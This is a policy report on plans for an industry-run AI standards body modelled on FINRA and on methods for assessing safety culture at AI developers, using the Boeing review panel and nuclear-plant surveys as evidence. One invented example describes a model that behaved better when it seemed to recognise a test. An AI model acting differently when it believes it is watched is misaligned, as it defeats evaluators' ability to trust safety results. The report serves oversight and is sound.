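The largest American developers have been planning their own regulator while governments debate licences. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Thomas (2026) says that he proposed a version for AI in April 2026 and that Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own plan in July.

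Under Hassabis's plan, developers would voluntarily share a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The leading developers would fund the body, and its board would include independent experts. If the tests worked well, they could later become a condition of market access, which would in effect make them a licensing requirement.

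The Trump administration considered a similar watchdog that month (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). The SEC would have overseen it, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026), and the government's effort stalled. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

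Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to call their AI safety group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They want to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. 李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists SAFA's planned tasks as supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specifying how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certifying auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself.

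The plan doesn't include a review of culture, but some of these tasks would involve examining conduct. For example, to judge whether a developer had kept a promise not to silence former employees, SAFA would have to read its exit agreements. SAFA's incident rules could require companies to disclose whether anyone had raised a warning beforehand. It could also certify some auditors in interviewing staff as well as testing models. The companies would have to choose to include each of these.

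FINRA writes rules for how brokers behave, examines firms, and can fine them or bar individuals from the industry. An AI body with similar powers could punish a manager who hid a test result. SAFA would have no legal authority to do this, and without government backing it couldn't stop a company from releasing a model. It might be able to expel a member, but the companies had not settled how membership would work. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to join the first round of assessments.

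SAFA's independence would also need attention. The candidates for scientific adviser reportedly include METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though the companies had not yet approached everyone on their list. Both know the field well, but Barnes would advise a body that certifies auditors while running an organisation that does similar work, and Christiano would help set standards for a company whose parent foundation he helps govern. Some people in the industry also worry that SAFA could keep out competitors, especially developers of open models.

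## Carrying out a culture assessment inside a developer

An assessor examining a developer's culture for a board, a regulator or a licensing authority would agree the scope and terms, collect documents, survey staff, interview people at every level and trace a few real decisions. The assessor would then compare these sources, grade and report the findings, and return later to check the remedies. A panel of outside experts took most of these steps at Boeing in 2023 and described its methods in detail.

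### The expert panel on Boeing

Congress ordered the review in 2020, after two 737 MAX crashes, in a law that changed how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft (Koenig, 2024). The panel published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

The panel had to judge whether Boeing's safety management fostered a culture in line with international aviation guidance, and whether the company had instilled "a commitment to safety above all other priorities". It also had to judge whether Boeing could make sound decisions on work the FAA delegates to it. Over 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them, but they must act independently of it, so they are in a position a bit like that of an AI developer's in-house evaluators.

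The law specified who should sit on the panel. Its 24 members included two people from NASA, one of them a psychologist from the agency's safety culture programme. The others were five FAA officials, six union representatives, eight people from airlines and other aviation manufacturers, two academics and a lawyer, who could not have worked for Boeing in the previous ten years. Some members were closer to the company. Two of the unions represented Boeing staff, and one FAA official managed the office that oversees Boeing's certification work. Such people know where to look for problems, but the panel also had to assess the FAA, which had selected its members.

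The panel first met in March 2023 and worked for almost a year. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys that Boeing and two unions had run. It also held more than 250 interviews over 11 weeks, each at least an hour long, with FAA employees and with Boeing staff from the production line to the board.

Boeing's safety system looked good on paper. Its procedures reflected the international and American frameworks. It had launched Speak Up, a confidential reporting portal, in 2019, and had separated the management of staff who act for the FAA from the design engineers whose work they check.

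The interviews, however, showed that employees doubted the portal was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, who did not consistently enter the reports into the company's safety system. Managers could end up investigating reports from staff whose pay and promotion they decided. Some engineers still answered to their old supervisors despite the new organisation chart. Interviewees also said that complaints of interference could be followed by consequences such as unrequested changes of assignment, like the tester's in the earlier example.

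The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, but gave no overall grade. It criticized Boeing because most employees had little grasp of terms such as "just culture", but this is one of its weaker findings, because an engineer can speak up without knowing the term. The report also gives no percentages from the seven surveys, only "many" or "some" employees, so readers can't tell how common each problem was.

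The panel asked Boeing to produce an action plan within six months. In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations and said it was tracking the completion of each (*Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, 2024).

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, Boeing had another serious accident when a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, concluded in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate for the two years before the accident and had lacked formal FAA oversight. The FAA had accepted that system in 2020 as meeting the intent of the relevant standards.

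In June 2025 the NTSB recommended that the FAA convene another independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture, CBS News reported. The FAA responded that it had "fundamentally changed" its oversight and was meeting the company every week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The accident happened before the first panel's report, so it isn't evidence of whether the recommendations worked. But the report came late, more than three years after the law, and a frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time.

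### Agreeing the scope and terms

An assessment of an AI developer could be much smaller than Boeing's. As a rough estimate, five or six assessors might need three or four months for a company with 1,000 staff.

The assessor should talk to the teams that create pressure as well as those under it. Evaluators and safety researchers may tell her that they fear launch dates, but not who sets the dates or why. She should also include product managers, executives, the board, contractors and people who left in the past two years.

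The assessor should agree the terms with the company in writing before she starts. She needs to choose the interviewees herself and speak to them without a manager or company lawyer in the room. The company should release current and former staff from any confidentiality agreement that would stop them talking to her. It may correct factual errors in her draft but may not change her conclusions. Her access and how she is paid also matter, for the same reasons as in any embedded assessment.

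Assessors should decide in advance what would count as good or bad evidence. The Boeing panel developed its criteria for judging interview answers after holding the interviews. Working in that order makes it easier for assessors to unintentionally choose criteria that confirm their first impressions.

### Documents, survey and interviews

The assessor starts with documents because they show what is supposed to happen. She asks for the safety framework and its past versions, a list of who is responsible for each risk, and records of recent release decisions. Bonus criteria, exit agreements, earlier staff surveys and the log of the reporting channel are more revealing, but a developer is less likely to volunteer them. At Boeing, the panel calculated from a public filing that product safety made up only about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022.

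The survey comes next, so that its results can guide the interviews. It should ask about events as well as feelings, because "In the past year, did you keep a concern about severe risk to yourself?" is harder to answer with a stock reply than "Do you feel safe speaking up?"

An assessor learns very little by asking people about their own virtue. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, surveyed workers at American nuclear plants. Statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns" averaged 6.54 out of 7, and plants' scores on these items had little connection with most measures of their performance.

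The assessor should interview everyone on the small teams that test for severe risks, plus a random sample of other staff, including middle managers. She should ask each person to describe the last time somebody raised doubts about a release, who heard about them and what happened next. If a person has never seen anyone raise doubts, that answer is also informative.

### What an 80% survey result can mean

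Suppose a developer has 1,000 staff, of whom 600 answer the survey and 480 say they feel able to raise concerns. The company could truthfully announce that 80% of respondents feel able to raise concerns. But nobody knows what the other 400 think, so the figure for all staff could be anywhere from 48% (480 of 1,000, if none of them feel able) to 88% (880 of 1,000, if all of them do).

The truth is probably somewhere in between, but not necessarily near the middle. Some people may not reply because they are frightened and doubt that the survey is anonymous, and others because they are content and don't bother.

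The assessor can narrow the range by interviewing some of the people who didn't reply. An outside survey firm can identify them by keeping a list of who has responded, separate from the answers. Suppose she picks 40 of the 400 at random, all 40 agree to talk and 20 say they feel able. Her best estimate is then that 200 of the 400 do, which makes 680 out of 1,000, or 68%. With a sample this small, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 62% to 74%, but that range is much narrower than 48% to 88%.

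The company-wide average can also hide a team in which most people don't feel able to raise concerns. Suppose all 20 members of the developer's evaluation team answered the survey and only 8 feel able to raise concerns. That is 40%, half the company-wide figure of 80%. If all 20 had felt able, the company-wide figure would have been 82% (492 of 600), so a board that saw only that figure would be unlikely to notice the team's problem.

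The assessor should therefore report results by team, but only where enough people replied. Ten replies is a sensible minimum. With fewer, a manager may be able to work out who gave which answer, so the assessor should rely on interviews instead.

### Tracing decisions from the first warning

Tracing how a decision was made shows the assessor what happened when somebody spoke up, rather than only what people say about speaking up in a survey. The assessor should pick three decisions from a full list that the company provides. These could be a release that went ahead despite an objection, one that the company delayed, and a routine one chosen at random.

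She should start with the earliest sign of trouble and work forwards. If she starts with the final approval and works backwards, she will find only the warnings that somebody thought worth passing on. In the invented case of the tester, the trail would have four documents:

1. The test log records that the model behaved better when it seemed to recognise a test.
2. The tester's message to her manager says that this casts doubt on the results.
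3. The manager's list describes it as a question for the next version.
4. The vice-president's form says that all required tests are complete.

Each document is accurate, but the doubt about the current release disappears between the second and the third. The assessor would ask the manager why. If he mentioned the two colleagues who had lost their teams, she could check whether they lost them because they had delayed launches. She should also look at what happened to the tester's pay and assignments over the following year.

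Some warnings are never written down. To find them, the assessor could ask every evaluator what doubts they had before the last launch, then look for those doubts in the records. If the evaluators name 12 doubts, but their managers recorded 8 and the executive who approved the release heard of 3, the assessor has a rough measure of how much bad news fails to reach senior management. Some of the 12 may have been trivial, so a technical expert would need to judge which ones the executive should have heard about.

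Three decisions can't represent a whole company. They are most useful for testing what the survey and interviews suggest.

### Comparing sources, grading and reporting

The sources will often conflict. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) describes a 2010 assessment of Norway's national rail administration in which the questionnaires and interviews gave different results. Rolfsen concludes that questionnaires alone are not enough.

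When sources conflict, the assessor should generally trust records of what happened more than statements about how people feel, and trust the people affected by a problem more than the managers who describe it. But a conflict can itself be a finding. If staff say they feel free to object and the records contain no objections, they may never have had reason to object, or may have objected only in conversation.

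The assessor should grade each part of the culture separately for each important group and say how confident she is in each grade. For example, she might write that the reporting channel works for product engineers but not for evaluators, with moderate confidence, because she interviewed 18 of the 20 evaluators and traced ten reports. She should also be able to answer "cannot tell". Morrow and colleagues point out that there is no established threshold for a healthy safety culture, so a single score out of 100 would suggest more precision than is possible.

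The full report should list every document and interview that the company refused. It should go to the board and to any authority that required the assessment. Staff should get a summary soon afterwards. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that sharing results well can help show front-line employees what became of their concerns.

The assessor should return after about six months, and again after a year, to trace new decisions rather than only confirm that the company has carried out its action plan. Rolfsen's follow-up in 2011 found that Norway's rail administration had put significant effort into remedies, but that these seemed to suffer from the same kinds of organisational failings they were meant to fix. The same could happen at an AI developer if leaders responded to complaints that they don't listen by designing a listening programme without consulting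 anyone else.

### Tests for the Code's seven indicators

The EU Code of Practice gives its seven indicators only as examples, but they make a reasonable checklist for a developer that has signed the code. The table restates them as tests, based on the wording in the Future of Life Institute's copy.

| Indicator | Test | Strong evidence | Weak evidence | Misleading evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
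| Tone from the top | Ask staff what leaders did when safety last clashed with a deadline | Staff in several teams describe the same costly decision, and records confirm it | The chief executive presented the framework to all staff | Everyone can recite the safety slogan |
| Challenge of decisions | Read every written objection to a release in the past year, and the replies | Some objections changed the decision, and the rest got reasons before launch | A policy lets anyone object | No recorded objections, which the company calls consensus |
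| Incentives and independence | Compare the pay and promotion of people who objected with those of their peers | Objectors do as well as their peers, and a manager lost pay for skipping a test | Safety counts for a few per cent of the bonus | A separate reporting line that exists only on the chart |
| Anonymous surveys | Get results by team from an outside firm and check them in interviews | High response and good results in every team that handles severe risk | A good company-wide average | A high score just after managers told staff how much it mattered |
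| Reporting channels | Follow ten reports to their outcome, then look for ten concerns from interviews in the log | Quick replies, visible changes, and most of the ten concerns in the log | A count of reports | No reports, presented as proof that nothing is wrong |
| Whistleblower policy | Ask random staff to find the policy and say whom they may contact outside the company | Most can do both within a few minutes | A yearly email with a link | Every employee clicked "I have read this" |
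| No retaliation | Check what happened to each person known to have reported a risk | They kept comparable work, and someone independent reviewed any action against them | A policy that forbids retaliation | No formal complaints of retaliation |

The tests on incentives and retaliation will usually involve very few people. If four employees objected to releases and one missed a promotion, no statistical comparison can show why. The assessor has to read the file, speak to the employee and her manager, and ask whether colleagues with similar records were promoted.

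The Code's last indicator concerns people who inform the authorities, but the company may not be able to identify them. An assessor should therefore also look at how the company treats people who raised concerns internally. If it punishes them, few colleagues will believe that it would spare someone who went to a regulator.

### Whether culture measures predict safety

Assessing culture is worthwhile only if culture is related to safety. Morrow and colleagues offer some of the best evidence that it is. In the summer of 2010, they surveyed workers at 63 American nuclear sites, which made up 97% of the country's operating plants. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site, 6,333 in total. Of these, 48% responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers. The final survey had 60 statements on subjects such as management's commitment to safety and willingness to raise concerns.

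They then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011. A correlation of –1 would mean that sites with better culture scores always had proportionately fewer problems, while 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Measure | Correlation with culture score, 2010 | 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | –0.37 | –0.27 |
| Safety allegations made to the regulator | –0.21 (not significant) | –0.36 |
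| Impurities in plant systems | –0.27 | –0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | –0.36 | –0.22 (not significant) |
| Injuries at work | 0.01 (not significant) | –0.25 (not significant) |

Across all 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were statistically significant, all in the expected direction. Chance alone would produce about one significant correlation. The measures overlap, so the 22 correlations aren't independent tests, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

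The relationships are modest, though. A correlation of –0.37 means that culture scores account for about 14% of the variation between sites in unplanned shutdowns. Assuming bell-shaped data, a site with a below-average culture score has a roughly 62% chance of also having more shutdowns than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. With 63 sites, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about –0.13 and –0.57.

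The study also can't show that culture causes safety. Shutdowns might make staff gloomier about their plant, and the 2010 figures include months before the survey. *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* (2006), written for the US nuclear regulator, likewise treated the influence as running in both directions. The 2011 results are better evidence, but they aren't adjusted for how each plant was already doing, so a plant with long-standing problems could score badly on everything in both years. Some of the 11 measures come from inspectors, who might mark a plant down partly because they sensed a poor culture.

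Morrow and colleagues review earlier research that had similar results. Pooled studies found correlations of –0.22 to –0.39 between safety culture and accidents or injuries. Studies that followed workplaces over time had mixed results. In one five-year study, the safety climate of work groups did not predict accidents in the following year, although people's safety behaviour did.

Some researchers think culture assessments can be worse than useless. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, studied a Dutch air force helicopter squadron. Its members had rated their culture on a five-step ladder from "pathological" to "generative", and most answers suggested a fairly mature culture. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor while taxiing. The co-pilot had seen the post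 but decided not to mention it to the others on board. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that some of the traits the squadron had rated as mature, such as members' freedom to use their own judgement, helped cause the accident.

The title claims too much, because one accident can't establish an inverse relationship. Even a squadron with an excellent culture will occasionally have an accident. Only 31 of the squadron's 76 members answered the survey, and the researchers themselves decided which accident findings matched which survey questions. But the case does show that a group can think of itself as open while one of its members keeps quiet at a critical moment. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen made a similar comparison for the Norwegian oil and gas platform Snorre Alpha, which had a culture survey in 2003 and a gas blowout in 2004. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues report that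 this survey also failed to predict what the investigators found.

On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, by contrast, a survey found safety concerns but didn't prevent the 2010 explosion, which killed 11 people. The confidential survey, conducted in the weeks before the explosion, found that many workers worried about safety and feared reprisals if they reported mistakes, according to a New York Times report quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Lloyd's Register, whose companies produced the reports, told Energy Voice that the rig's owner, Transocean, had commissioned the work to understand its safety culture. The case has its own bias, because a similar survey from a rig that never exploded would not have made the news.

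None of these studies covers AI companies, and Morrow and colleagues don't know whether their results apply to other industries. Their study would be hard to repeat at frontier developers because there are so few. With 13 companies, a correlation would have to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, and none in the table is that strong. Researchers could instead check whether teams with poor survey results skip more tests or report incidents later. Developers would have to share the data, and teams within one company influence each other, but a few years of results would be much better than relying on figures from nuclear reactors.

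For now, a poor culture score is a good reason to look more closely at a team, but culture scores aren't strong enough evidence to justify reducing scrutiny of the team's models.

### How assessments go wrong

Staff may give coached answers. Some of the Boeing panel's interviewees mentioned that the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and the panel noticed that interviewees asked very few questions. A briefing can be innocent, since employees may want to know their rights. Coaching is more likely if people in different teams use the same phrases, or describe policy when asked about a specific event. The assessor can ask each person what the briefing covered and request any slides.

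People who fear being identified often skip the question about which team they work in, choose the neutral answer or leave the comment box empty. A much lower response rate in one team is also a warning. If 75% of product staff reply but only 35% of evaluators do, the assessor should find out why before looking at the evaluators' answers. She can reduce the fear of identification by offering interviews away from the office and leaving out quotations that colleagues could recognise.

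Confidentiality agreements can weaken an assessment by stopping staff from talking. One sign of this is former employees declining to be interviewed or breaking off in the middle of a story. The agreements can also restrict the assessor. Members of the Boeing panel signed one with the company and another with the FAA, which kept proprietary information out of the report and prevented members from using assistants to go through thousands of pages. A reader may suspect such restrictions when a report has many general conclusions but almost no examples.

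Assessors can mistake an unused reporting channel for good news. At Boeing, many concerns never reached Speak Up because employees took them to their managers, so a low count in the portal would have been a poor measure of how many problems there were. One warning sign is a mismatch between the log and the interviews, such as an almost empty log at a company where half the interviewees can describe a recent concern. Reports that go straight to a regulator are another. In Morrow and colleagues' study, sites where staff saw less of a questioning attitude tended to have more allegations to the regulator in both years examined.

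Fast staff turnover can make a culture seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose 60 people in a department of 100 feel able to speak up. Over the next year, 20 of the other 40 leave, and the company replaces them with 20 newcomers. The newcomers have never had a bad experience there, so they say they feel able to speak up. The survey score rises from 60% to 80%, although nobody has changed their mind. The assessor can detect this by splitting the results by length of service and interviewing people who left.

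Finally, companies can game any number they know matters. Boeing counted how many employees had completed its safety training but didn't measure whether they had learned anything, and executives had to complete the training as part of their long-term bonus scheme. A target can also distract a company even if nobody cheats. According to US Chemical Safety Board investigators cited by Insurance Journal (2012), companies and regulators before the Deepwater Horizon explosion largely judged offshore safety by routine injuries such as trips and falls, rather than by how well companies controlled the risk of a catastrophe. The injury rate was the only one of Morrow and colleagues' 11 measures with no significant link to overall culture in either year.

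Gaming usually shows up as an improvement in one measure while related measures stay the same. If a developer's speak-up score rises by 15 points but evaluators raise objections and executives change decisions no more often than before, the assessor should ask what managers said to their teams before the survey.
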